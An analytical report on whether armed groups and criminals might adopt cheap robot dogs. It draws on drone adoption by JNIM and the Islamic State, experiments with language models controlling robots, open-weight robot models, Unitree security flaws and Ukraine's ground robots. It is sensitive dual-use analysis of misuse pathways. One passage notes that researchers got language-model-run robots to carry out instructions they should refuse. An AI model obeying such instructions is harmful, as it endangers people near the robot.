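A JNIM drone attack in Togo in April 2025 killed five soldiers, and another two months later injured more than 30 recruits at a training centre. The attacks have also given JNIM dramatic footage. JNIM often combines drones with ground assaults, so it is hard to say how much the drones contribute.

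Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents (4 percent), so JNIM has not yet faced the jamming that drove the small group in Myanmar back to ground fighting.

### Groups that held back

Dass found that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, had not carried out an armed drone attack by October 2025. It seemed better placed than JNIM to do so because it controls territory, has recruited engineers and has close ties to the Houthis in Yemen, who are expert users of armed drones. It had also used drones to coordinate and film an assault on an American base in Kenya in January 2020.

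One reason Al-Shabaab has not started using armed drones may be that a delivery failed. In September 2024, forces in Puntland, in north-eastern Somalia, arrested seven men who were smuggling armed drones, probably for the group. But ordinary drones were still on sale, and poorer groups had managed with those. Al-Shabaab may have been satisfied with its other weapons. Dass expects it to start eventually but gives no date, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

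The Islamic State's branch in Mozambique used drones to find targets in 2020 and 2021, and Dass also lists it among the groups that had not moved on to attacks. The UN report describes much older cases. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, planned an attack with remote-controlled helicopters, but it used no aircraft when it attacked the Tokyo subway two years later. In 2002 the Colombian military recovered nine model aeroplanes that the FARC had probably used to smuggle drugs. Regular drone attacks in Colombia began more than 20 years later.

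A group that owns drones, or has even used them in battle, may therefore go years without attacking with them. If a militia filmed itself with a robot dog, that would be a reason to pay attention, but it would not show that an attack was close.

### Which conditions hold for robot dogs

The table compares the conditions in the three successful cases with those for robot dogs today.

| Condition | Islamic State | Myanmar | JNIM | Robot dogs in 2026 |
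|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open retail supply | Yes | Yes, until late 2024 | Probably | Yes |
| People with hobby or work experience | Some | Many | Unclear | Very few |
| Territory in which to practise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and robots need less of it |
| An example to copy | Few | Few at first | Several | Almost none |
| A pressing need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

These conditions make adoption easier but do not guarantee it. Al-Shabaab could buy drones, had skilled people and territory, and could copy the Houthis, but it still held back. Open retail supply also doesn't distinguish adopters from other groups well, since almost everyone has had access to the same online shops.

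Robot dogs are easy to buy, although far fewer companies make them than make most consumer electronics. A buyer can practise with one in a warehouse or a yard, so holding territory matters less than it does for drones. That helps lone attackers and criminals more than insurgents, who usually have plenty of space.

The lack of an example to copy is a bigger obstacle, but that could change quickly. The Islamic State released its best-known video of drone attacks in January 2017. Iraqi government forces were copying the method within months, and that October Mexican authorities arrested four men who had an armed drone. Rassler considers it possible, but not proven, that the Mexican case was an imitation. No armed group has yet released comparable footage of a robot dog, and the footage from Haiti shows little that others would want to copy.

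A need for the technology is harder to create. Myanmar's resistance had no air force and faced fortified bases that it could not reach without drones. JNIM was under attack from government drones and wanted to hit back. A robot dog does not solve that kind of problem for most groups. The most likely exceptions are groups that fight or smuggle in tunnels and buildings, where drones work badly.

Skill is the condition that technology is most likely to change. Farm drones were familiar in Myanmar before the war, but Unitree has sold too few robot dogs for many fighters to have used one at work or as a hobby. A person can learn to steer a robot dog by remote control in an afternoon. Getting it to do a useful job in an unfamiliar building takes programming or a lot of practice, unless a language model can do most of that work.

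## Experiments with language models controlling robots

In 2026, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes to get a robot dog's sensors working and write the software to drive it, which had taken four people working without AI six hours. The model still could not get the robot to bring back a beach ball.

With language models, people need much less programming skill to use a legged robot, but the robot is still unreliable when nobody is steering it. The models also add little for someone willing to steer by hand, because the robot comes with a controller that a beginner can use.

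### Project Fetch

Both results come from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025 with eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots. The organisers split them at random into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

Each team had to make a Unitree Go2 fetch a beach ball. They began with the handheld controller that comes with the robot. Then they had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and laser scanner and steer it with their own program. Finally, they had to write a program that would find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

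The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. The difference in speed was larger. Four programming tasks that both teams finished took 181 minutes with Claude and 361 minutes without it.

Connecting to the robot caused the most trouble. There are several ways to do it and a lot of wrong advice online. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint, so the difference between the teams' times probably understates how much Claude helped.

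The team without Claude wrote a control program and plotted the robot's position faster, but its program was harder to use because it showed the operator occasional still pictures, while the other team had live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

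An experiment with two teams on one day cannot give precise estimates. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so they were better than most people at getting help from it and perhaps worse at working without it. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and calls the tasks "practically trivial".

Ten months later, Anthropic repeated most of the programming tasks without a team. In this follow-up, also titled *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), humans only plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and moves to the next task. Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest in each of three runs.

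| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks in the repeat | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, could not connect to the robot by itself. Ilie and colleagues say Anthropic had made no special effort since then to improve its models' robotics skills, so the next general models may well be better still.

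Opus 4.7 could walk the robot round behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not correct the robot's movements as the ball rolled off course. People could do this with the handheld controller after some practice. Expertise still helped, as a researcher with more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically.

The robot in the experiment may not have been cheap. RoboHorizon's *Anthropic's Claude AI Teaches a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2025) puts its price at $16,900, about twelve times the launch price of the basic Go2. RoboHorizon is a minor site and does not explain the figure, but it would be plausible for a version that Unitree sells to developers. If the figure is right, someone who wants to program a robot for misuse has to pay far more than the advertised price, even with a language model's help.

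### Finding the way round a building

A smuggler or a scout would want a robot that can travel without constant supervision. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several companies' language models on this task and found that the results depended as much on how the model was connected to the robot as on which model was used.

The models did badly when they had to control the joints directly. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation between commands. Even then, no model got a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor.

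The models did much better when a ready-made movement controller handled the legs and the model only had to set the speed and direction. This is the set-up that matters in practice, because a Go2 comes with such a controller. On eleven simulated navigation tasks, such as getting through a maze or returning to the start from memory, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. The score includes credit for partial progress, so the robot completed fewer tasks than it suggests.

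The models failed mostly because they lost track of where the robot was. A compass reading helped every model, and more than most extra camera views did. On one long course, the models had to plan the route in advance from a map, and neither of the two strongest Claude models ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

Berman and colleagues also tested various models on a real Go2 in an office. Each model had to steer the robot once round the corridors using only its camera, and every model failed. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others turned too far and sent the robot back the way it had come. One model detected a small bin ahead but classed it as out of the way and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sent the robot towards a glass door because it had misidentified a reflection as the table it was looking for.

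These trials were informal and had few runs, but a better-controlled experiment with a simpler robot had similar results. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in everyday settings. The robot had to deliver butter to somebody in an office. It had no arm and could steer around obstacles by itself, so the experiment mostly tested the models' planning and common sense.

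Each model tried each of the six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand. The best model differs from row to row in the table.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 100% |
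| Wait until the recipient confirms taking it | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts (40 percent), against 95 percent for people. With so few attempts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 58 percent, still far below the human rate. Sharrock and colleagues thought that even the 60 percent for route planning was mostly luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line without regard for walls.

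The models in Butter-Bench all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. However, long jobs are unforgiving. If a job has n steps and the robot completes each with probability p, regardless of how the others went, the chance of finishing the job is

P(success) = pⁿ

A robot that completes each step correctly 95 percent of the time finishes a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time. A person who watches the camera and takes over when something goes wrong can raise that completion rate a great deal, but then the robot needs an operator again.

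Models trained specifically for navigation may already be more useful than general chat models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes AsyncVLA, a system that reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85 percent of trials run by its developers. Another model, Qwen-VLA, completed 59.6 percent of the routes in a standard simulated test. Nobody has tested these models and the chat models in the same office, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

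### Backflips and useful work

Videos of robots doing backflips suggest much more ability than these tests do. Unitree had already programmed the robot dogs in Project Fetch to dance, stand on their hind legs and do backflips, so the teams only had to find the commands.

Athletic movement depends mostly on the robot's own body, which its makers know exactly and can simulate as often as they like. Kadam and Parsa describe SONIC, a humanoid movement controller with at most 42 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its developers trained it on 700 hours of recorded human movement. Handling objects is harder because the robot doesn't know their shape, weight or slipperiness, and a small mistake can ruin the attempt.

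Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement, are meant to solve this. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested ten of them on 18 real tasks with robot arms, such as putting something in a safe or inserting tubes. The best, π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8 percent. The next best managed 7.2 percent, and one model failed every time.

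Human experts controlled the same arms remotely and succeeded every time. Each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data, so a beginner would do worse. But their result shows the hardware was good enough and the AI was the problem. Someone who wants to misuse a robot arm today is much better off with a practised human operator than with an AI.

Success rates are far higher on easy tasks. *RoboChallenge* (2025) introduced a set of 30 tasks for real robot arms, and *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026) gives the best model's success rate for each kind of skill. The rate was 85 percent for picking something up, 40 percent for tasks that require steps in a certain order, and 13.3 percent for handling soft objects like cloth. Spirit v1.5, the model that scored 85 percent, succeeded only once in 180 attempts on RoboDojo's harder tasks.

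High scores can also drop sharply when the scene changes. Kadam and Parsa report that two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90 percent on a popular simulated test and then 0 percent after researchers moved the objects slightly. The drop was smaller in *X2Real* (2026), another simulated test, where one model's success rate fell from 53.9 percent in familiar conditions to 34.3 percent in unfamiliar ones. Anyone using a robot in a place its developers have never seen, as a criminal or an insurgent usually would, should expect results more like the lower scores.

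Robots do better when developers train them for a narrow set of jobs. Kadam and Parsa's survey describes a system called WholeBodyVLA that completed 78 percent of its tasks on a humanoid that had to move around and handle objects. The field is also moving faster than some experts expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* is an interview with a roboticist whose test of everyday tasks was beaten within months. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

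Poor manipulation matters less for robot dogs than for humanoids. A basic Go2 has no arm, so it can't open doors, but it can still carry a bag strapped to its back or film the inside of a building.

### Who gains from easier programming

In the price-threshold model, language models mainly reduce the cost of training and support. The hypothetical armed group that was new to robots spent $320,000 of its $400,000 on training and support, so halving that cost would cut its total spending by 40 percent, compared with 10 percent from halving the price of the robots. The hypothetical individual spent $500 of $4,500 on training and support, so halving that cost would save about 6 percent.

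Those figures probably overstate the benefit to the group and understate the benefit to the individual. Much of the group's spending would go on repairs and operators' pay. A language model can't repair robots, and it would reduce the number of operators only if the robots could work unsupervised, which they can't yet do reliably. The individual may be short of expertise rather than money, and a chatbot now supplies some of that expertise.

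This help is most useful to people who need more than remote control but less than full autonomy, such as a smuggler who wants a robot to follow a familiar route and alert him when it gets stuck. It is less useful to a lone attacker who plans to use one robot once, because he can steer it himself.

Language models also make drones easier to program. In mid-2026 Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested 15 models on writing software for a small drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and compared each model's results with those of programs its staff had written with AI help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's programs at least once on four of the five parts, and on average on three.

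On a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the staff's version did. But it could not fly the drone from one room to another, because its map of the office was wrong and it mistook a wall for a doorway. All the models did worst at making that map. The tests used one floor plan, slow flight and few people, so they provide little evidence about performance outdoors or in a crowd.

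If the same software makes both drones and robot dogs easier to use, a smuggler who preferred a drone in 2023 still has reason to prefer one. Language models would make robot dogs more attractive relative to drones only if they helped more with walking robots than with flying ones, or if they made robots reliable in tunnels and buildings. So far, both kinds of robot still get lost indoors when language models control them.

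### Hosted models and open weights

Hosted models such as Claude and Google's Gemini run on their providers' computers. The user sends instructions and pictures over the internet and gets back text, code or commands. The provider can keep records, and it can also refuse a request or close an account, which would stop a robot that relies on the model for every decision.

According to Kadam and Parsa, Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running the code for it. Google has not published details of the method.

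The provider has less control when the model only helps to write software. Opus 4.7 wrote about a thousand lines of code for the Go2, and code like that would keep working on a laptop after Anthropic closed the user's account. Such requests are also hard to judge, since a hobbyist and a smuggler would both ask for help connecting a camera. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have got robots run by language models to carry out instructions they should refuse.

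Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Its developer can't see what users do with it, cut them off or recall the copies. Several good vision-language-action models are open-weight. The success rates in the table come from RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, on which expert human operators scored 76 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Success rate |
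|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | One data-centre graphics card | 0.02% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | Ordinary graphics cards or even processors | 0.85% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3 billion | One data-centre card for an earlier version | 1.3% |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | One consumer graphics card | 6.5% |

RoboDojo's tasks are so hard that the best of the 30 models scored only 8.8 percent. The table shows that a model small enough to run on a home computer can come close to the leaders. It also shows that free software for cheap hardware may be nearly useless for difficult work.

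Open robotics models are not clearly behind closed ones. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a roboticist's review of three public rankings, found no clear winner and listed Spirit, an open-source model from a Chinese start-up, among the leaders in one. However, many companies keep their best robot models private, so public rankings are incomplete.

Some open models particularly suit Unitree's robots. The chip company NVIDIA trained version N1.6 of GR00T partly on recordings of a G1 walking and handling objects, and the licence of N1.7 lets anyone use and modify it. Unitree has also released models, including UnifoLM-WMA-0 in 2025 and UnifoLM-VLA-0 in 2026, but these are mainly for handling objects and would be of little use for sending a robot dog across a town. NaVILA is more relevant to that task because its developers designed it to guide legged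 robots from spoken-style directions. It has 8 billion parameters and processes about one picture a second on a single RTX 4090, an expensive gaming graphics card.

Very few of these models run on the robot. Kadam and Parsa found that every model whose hardware was named ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics card or in the cloud. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts, which would soon drain a Go2's battery. In practice, a computer elsewhere sends commands by radio, so the robot still depends on that link, much as it does under remote control.

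AsyncVLA suggests a way around this. Its large model runs on a distant computer, while a small one on the robot adjusts the commands to what the camera currently shows. The robot can tolerate delays of up to six seconds, so it still needs a connection, but a poor one is enough. Compressing a large model until it fits on the robot would remove the need for a connection, but Kadam and Parsa list this as an unsolved problem.

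After downloading a model, developers usually have to train it further on recordings of their particular robot doing the job. TinyVLA, a compact model, needs about 50 demonstrations per task. The training can be quick, and VLA-Adapter, another small model, takes eight hours on a single consumer graphics card. Recording the demonstrations requires a working robot, a suitable place and somebody who can already do the job by remote control. An armed group could manage that more easily than a lone attacker, who may have no reason to bother.

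### Security flaws in robots on sale

Someone who takes over another person's robot doesn't have to buy one. In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that outsiders could get into some of Unitree's older Go1 robot dogs through a remote-access service the company had not told customers about. Unitree said it had shut the service down.

In September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a more serious flaw in the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. It let anyone within short wireless range take full control of the robot. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers in updates. Robots without the updates remain vulnerable. The US government has since used flaws like these to justify restrictions.

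Taking over a robot this way would be of limited use to most criminals. They would have to find a vulnerable robot nearby, and robot dogs are still rare. The robot would start wherever its owner had left it, with whatever charge remained in the battery, and they would control it only until somebody noticed and switched it off. A burglar might find the view from its camera more useful than its ability to move.

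The flaws would matter more if robots became common, because one mistake by a manufacturer can affect every robot of the same model. Neither disclosure described criminals using the flaws. Taking over one robot at close range in a demonstration is also much easier than controlling many in different places at once.

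## Ground robots used by armies, police and armed groups

Ukraine's forces sent ground robots on 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026, about eleven times as many as a year earlier. Nearly all of those robots ran on wheels or tracks. Robot dogs have also been used in the war, but only in small numbers and mostly for scouting.

Armies have therefore found many uses for ground robots, but very few that require legs. A small drone would also usually serve an attacker better than a robot dog of about the same price, though its advantage is smaller inside buildings.

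### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukrainian units log robot missions in their planning software, and government specialists check the entries. The monthly totals come from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* and, for November 2025 and March 2026, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026).

| Month | Supply and evacuation missions |
|---|---|
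| November 2025 | over 2,900 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | over 9,000 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| August 2026 | 25,136 |
| November 2026 | 31,769 |

In the first months of 2026, the growth in missions came from more units using robots. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, puts the number of units at 117 in January and 230 in May. Each unit averaged a little over 60 missions in both months. Some of the earlier growth may only reflect better reporting, because the software had no option for logging these missions until late 2025. Units also have an incentive to report every mission, because they earn points for verified missions and can exchange them for equipment.

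The number of robots Ukraine has is less clear. The defence ministry ordered more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for 2025, according to its *Machines instead of people* (2026). That implies a little over 11,000 in 2025, but RobotToday's *Future Warfare* says the ministry delivered more than 15,000 that year. *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Kuzio, 2026) notes that an official announced a plan for 15,000 in early 2025, so RobotToday may be reporting the planned number as the number delivered.

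President Zelenskyy's target for 2026 is more than 50,000 ground robots. In May, LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) described that target as already in doubt, and one soldier LB.ua interviewed said his unit had gone four or five months without any. A tax exemption had expired in January, adding 20 percent to the price, so the same budget bought about 17 percent fewer robots, which matters to a user who has to keep replacing them.

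The TERMIT, a tracked robot that carries 300 kg, starts at $12,000, according to the Odessa Journal. Small Wars Journal puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian research centre KSE Institute, estimates that companies made $252 million worth of ground robots in 2025. If they made between 11,000 and 15,000 robots, the average price was $17,000 to $23,000, which is consistent with the other two sources.

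Ukrainian companies made $6.3 billion worth of aerial drones in the same year, 25 times as much. KSE Institute thinks ground robots developed more slowly because drone makers could start with ready-made parts, training courses and software. Demand for drones was also higher, and buyers had a better idea of what they would get. An armed group choosing between the two would also find ready-made parts, training and software easier to get for drones.

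### Mostly supply work, with heavy losses

In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko. Kuzio puts the supply share lower, at nearly 50 percent in 2025, and KSE Institute found that supply robots made up 61 percent of the market by value that year. The estimates measure different things, since a supply robot can make many trips while some combat robots are used up in one. Tencore, which makes the TERMIT, has delivered more than 4,000 robots and says that "a very small number" do combat work (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

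Combat robots get most of the publicity. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes an armed robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025. The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so soldiers stayed nearby.

RobotToday says a typical supply robot survives seven or eight trips, but doesn't explain how this was measured. At that rate, the 203,019 missions between January and November 2026 would have used up about 27,000 robots, which is high but possible given how many Ukraine was ordering. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* mentions a single TERMIT that made 18 trips in a month, but soldiers are more likely to talk about robots that last than about ones that break down early.

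The maker of the TERMIT said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* reports that one battalion's robots failed to reach wounded soldiers in four out of five attempts. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before a seventh brought him back alive.

Russian losses of ground robots are hard to count. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 in 2026, but its General Staff lists only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger figure may include robots that Ukraine damaged but did not destroy.

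At RobotToday's prices and survival rate, each trip costs $2,000 to $2,300 in lost robots and delivers 150 to 200 kg. That is cheap for an army that would otherwise risk a driver's life, but a smuggler moving the same weight along an ordinary road would be much better off using a van.

The robots also need many people to operate and maintain them. A soldier told LB.ua that only about 10 of Ukraine's roughly 100 brigades use ground robots well, mainly those with workshops, trained staff and enough publicity to raise money. An officer who founded a school for operators listed the specialists he needs, including radio technicians, electrical engineers, mechanics and welders. Bidochko adds that each extra robot generally requires another operator. These accounts support Gilli and Gilli's argument that the supporting system is harder to acquire than the machine.

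Bidochko also warns that Ukraine's results reflect the conditions of its war: too few soldiers, a front line that barely moves and supply routes that drones constantly watch. Few armed groups fight under those conditions. Myanmar's resistance comes closer than most, but a group that travels by motorbike has much less use for a robot that moves at 10 km/h.

### Robot dogs in armies and police forces

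Militaries use legged robots most regularly for guard duty. RobotToday reports that the US Air Force uses the Vision 60, a quadruped from the American company Ghost Robotics, to patrol its base perimeters, and that the Marine Corps uses it for reconnaissance. Ghost Robotics has also demonstrated an armed version. The Vision 60 costs more than $150,000, about a hundred times as much as a basic Go2.

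China's best-known military use of robot dogs was in a joint exercise with Cambodia. In May 2024 state television showed Unitree B1 quadrupeds taking part. Procurement documents show that the Chinese army has sought robot dogs, but public sources do not show how many it has or what it does with them. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, found that Unitree based its most successful quadrupeds on innovations that the US military had helped to fund.

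In March 2024 the newspaper Haaretz reported that Israel's army was trying out robot dogs in Gaza to keep soldiers out of danger. The Salvadoran robots in Haiti were also part of a real operation, but nobody has established what they did there.

Ukraine has tried several models of robot dog. In August 2024 soldiers in Toretsk, a town on the front line, posted footage of one jumping, rolling and running beside a soldier. Savage (2024), in *Ukraine conflict*, thought it looked like a Unitree Go2 and called the footage promotional in style. That month reporters watched a demonstration of another model, and Fortune's *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line* (2024) said robot dogs could soon be a common sight at the front. More than two years later, robot dogs are still uncommon there, although other ground robots are common.

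Ukraine has used some robot dogs for scouting. 112.ua's *Robot dogs costing €8k 'sniff out' Russian soldiers on the front* relays a report in the German newspaper Bild that Ukraine was using more than 30 of them in the Donbas region. They searched trenches and undergrowth where aerial drones could not see. The Kyiv Post cites a Ukrainian army post that describes similar scouting in forests and towns, with an operator controlling the robot or the robot following a set route. Both accounts originated with people who have an interest in making the robots look good.

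Ukraine probably has so few robot dogs because they carry too little. Ukrainian supply robots typically move 200 to 300 kg, and it would take about 30 to 40 basic Go2s to carry that. Price does not explain the small number. Thirty robot dogs at €8,000 each cost €240,000, a tiny fraction of what the country spends on wheeled and tracked robots, which cost more apiece.

Police forces use robot dogs mainly to look inside buildings before officers enter. In March 2024 Massachusetts State Police sent a Boston Dynamics Spot into a house where an armed man had barricaded himself. According to the police, the robot searched the two main floors, went down to the basement and found the man, who shot it. The search required a robot that could use stairs.

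### Humanoid trials

Two Phantom MK-1 humanoids, made by the American company Foundation, went to Ukraine for testing in February 2026. They mainly handled supply tasks in dangerous areas, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026). Each costs about $150,000 and carries about 20 kg, while a TERMIT carries fifteen times as much for less than a tenth of the price. The Phantom is also not waterproof, and its battery does not last long enough for large-scale use.

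Foundation gave investors and reporters a more hopeful account. Its chief executive said the trial had shown the robots' potential, and the company believes humanoids could be useful in bunkers and other spaces built for people, according to dev.ua. The US Army is interested enough to hold a competition for humanoid robots, but Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, describes it as exploratory. For now, a much cheaper machine can do almost everything a humanoid could do for an armed group.

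### Use by armed groups and criminals

None of the robots described so far belonged to an armed group, a criminal organisation or a lone attacker. But armed groups have at least experimented with remote-controlled ground vehicles. In January 2016 Sky News broadcast captured footage of Islamic State members in Raqqa working on remote-controlled cars. The footage showed development work, not an attack, and a converted car is much simpler than a walking robot.

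The purchase price of ground robots alone would not stop a well-funded insurgent group from acquiring them. Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion told LB.ua that it had never received state funding for its evacuation robots, and that charities, Ukrainians living abroad and other donors had provided them all. As part of the armed forces, however, the battalion can draw on trained soldiers and military communications that an insurgent group would have to supply for itself.

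The lack of a well-known case of non-state use is better evidence about attacks than about quieter uses. Suppose d is the probability that any one use becomes public. The chance that n separate uses all stay hidden is then

P(no report) = (1 − d)ⁿ

An attack with a robot dog would be so unusual that reporters would almost certainly cover it. If each attack has a 90 percent chance of being reported, the chance that two attacks both go unreported is 1 percent. A smuggler's delivery is much easier to miss. If each delivery has a 2 percent chance of being reported, the chance that 30 deliveries all go unreported is about 55 percent. These probabilities are invented, but an attack is probably much more likely to be reported than a delivery.

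Conflict databases might not record even attacks by ground robots. ACLED's "air/drone strike" label does not clearly cover them, so a robot might appear only in an event's notes. Governments might also list a captured robot under a broader heading such as electronics. Police seizure records would be a better place to look for smuggling than conflict data.

### A drone and a robot dog at about the same price

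DJI launched the Air 3, a folding camera drone, in the same month as the Go2 and at a similar price. The next table compares the makers' published figures for both and for one tracked robot, the TERMIT.

| | DJI Air 3 | Basic Unitree Go2 | TERMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,099 | about $1,400 | from $12,000 |
| Weight | 0.72 kg | about 15 kg | 280 kg |
| Rated load | none | about 7 kg | 300 kg |
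| Top speed | 76 km/h | 9 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Running time | up to 46 minutes | 1 to 2 hours | up to 12 hours |
| Control distance | up to 20 km | short-range wireless | up to 20 km |

These are best-case figures. The drone's range reaches 20 km only in open country and with an American radio setting, and European rules roughly halve it. Savage gives a higher load (10 kg) and speed (18 km/h) for a Go2, but also a price of about $2,800, so those figures probably describe a better version.

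The drone is usually the better buy for an attacker because it is faster and can fly over obstacles such as fences, ditches and parked cars. It covers 3 km in under two and a half minutes, while a Go2 robot dog at full speed needs 20. The drone's camera also views a wide area from above, while the robot dog's camera is at knee height. Anyone the robot dog meets can shut a door on it or pick it up.

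A drone operator can be in another village, but a basic Go2 relies on Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Its operator therefore has to stay close unless the robot's mobile-network link works in the country where it is being used.

Drones are also easier to learn to operate. A ground robot's operator has to judge slopes, mud and holes from a low camera, and Small Wars Journal reports that training people to do this is harder than it looks. Learning to steer a robot dog through a bombed street would take longer than the afternoon estimated earlier, which applies to flat floors.

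The robot dog can carry more and run longer than the Air 3 drone, which has no rated load. Larger drones can carry loads, and KSE Institute describes Ukrainian models that carry up to 15 kg over 15 to 20 km. A robot dog also uses little power when standing still, whereas a drone drains its battery by hovering. According to RobotToday, the Vision 60 can walk for three hours or stay on standby for 21.

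Neither the drone nor the robot dog is clearly quieter. A drone's rotors are easy to hear outdoors when it flies low, and a robot dog's motors and footsteps are easy to hear in a quiet corridor. Unitree does not list a noise level for the Go2, so the two can't be compared from published specifications.

Indoors, the drone loses much of its advantage. Speed is little use in a corridor, satellite navigation works badly, and a drone that clips a door frame may crash, while a robot dog would only bump into it. Walls weaken both machines' radio links. The robot dog can carry a load to where it is needed and stay there. Tunnels, warehouses and large empty buildings are similar, as long as the floor is fairly clear and the doors are open.

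### Stairs, rubble and the case for legs

Legged robots seem unlikely to spread as drones have for moving goods outdoors, because wheeled and flying robots will probably always be cheaper. A TERMIT costs $40 for each kilogram it can carry, compared with $200 per kilogram for a basic Go2. Ukraine has bought very few robot dogs, even though its wheeled and tracked robots often get stuck in craters, clay and undergrowth.

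Legged robots have no clear advantage in damaged buildings either. Ukraine's State Emergency Service received 40 tracked Colossus robots to enter burning and damaged buildings, according to Kuzio. Tracked bomb-disposal robots have climbed stairs for many years. RobotToday says humanoids can cope with stairs and rubble but gives no test results, while Militarnyi says they often lose their balance.

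The evidence that legs help is strongest for ordinary stairs. The Massachusetts police robot moved between floors during a real search, and its maker rates it for steps up to 30 cm high. It also fits in a household hallway and can turn round on a landing, which many tracked robots of similar ability cannot do easily.

That robot is a Spot, though, which launched at $74,500. The cheapest robot dogs are weakest at climbing stairs, the one ability that would make legs worth having. Unitree rates the basic Go2 for steps of only about 15 cm, and a step in a house is commonly 17 to 20 cm high. A Go2 may manage some staircases, but a buyer could not count on it.

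A further fall in prices would matter most for robots that can reliably climb ordinary stairs, which cheap drones and cheap wheeled robots don't do well. Even if such a robot cost $1,400 instead of tens of thousands of dollars, few criminals and armed groups might buy one, because most of their work happens outdoors or on roads. Legged robots could remain far rarer than drones but still be the obvious choice for some indoor tasks, such as a burglar checking the upper floor of a house.

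## What controls on commercial drones achieved

At the end of February 2017, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, blocked its products from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria. The Islamic State's drone campaign peaked that spring.

Later controls, some of which had other aims, have not done much better against armed groups. A few made drones more expensive or harder to get, especially where a government could police the border, but there is no good evidence that any stopped a determined group.

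Researchers can compare hostile drone use before and after each new rule, but these comparisons are weak evidence of the rules' effects. Governments tend to tighten rules in the middle of a war, when attackers' needs and defenders' equipment are also changing.

### No-fly zones in DJI's software

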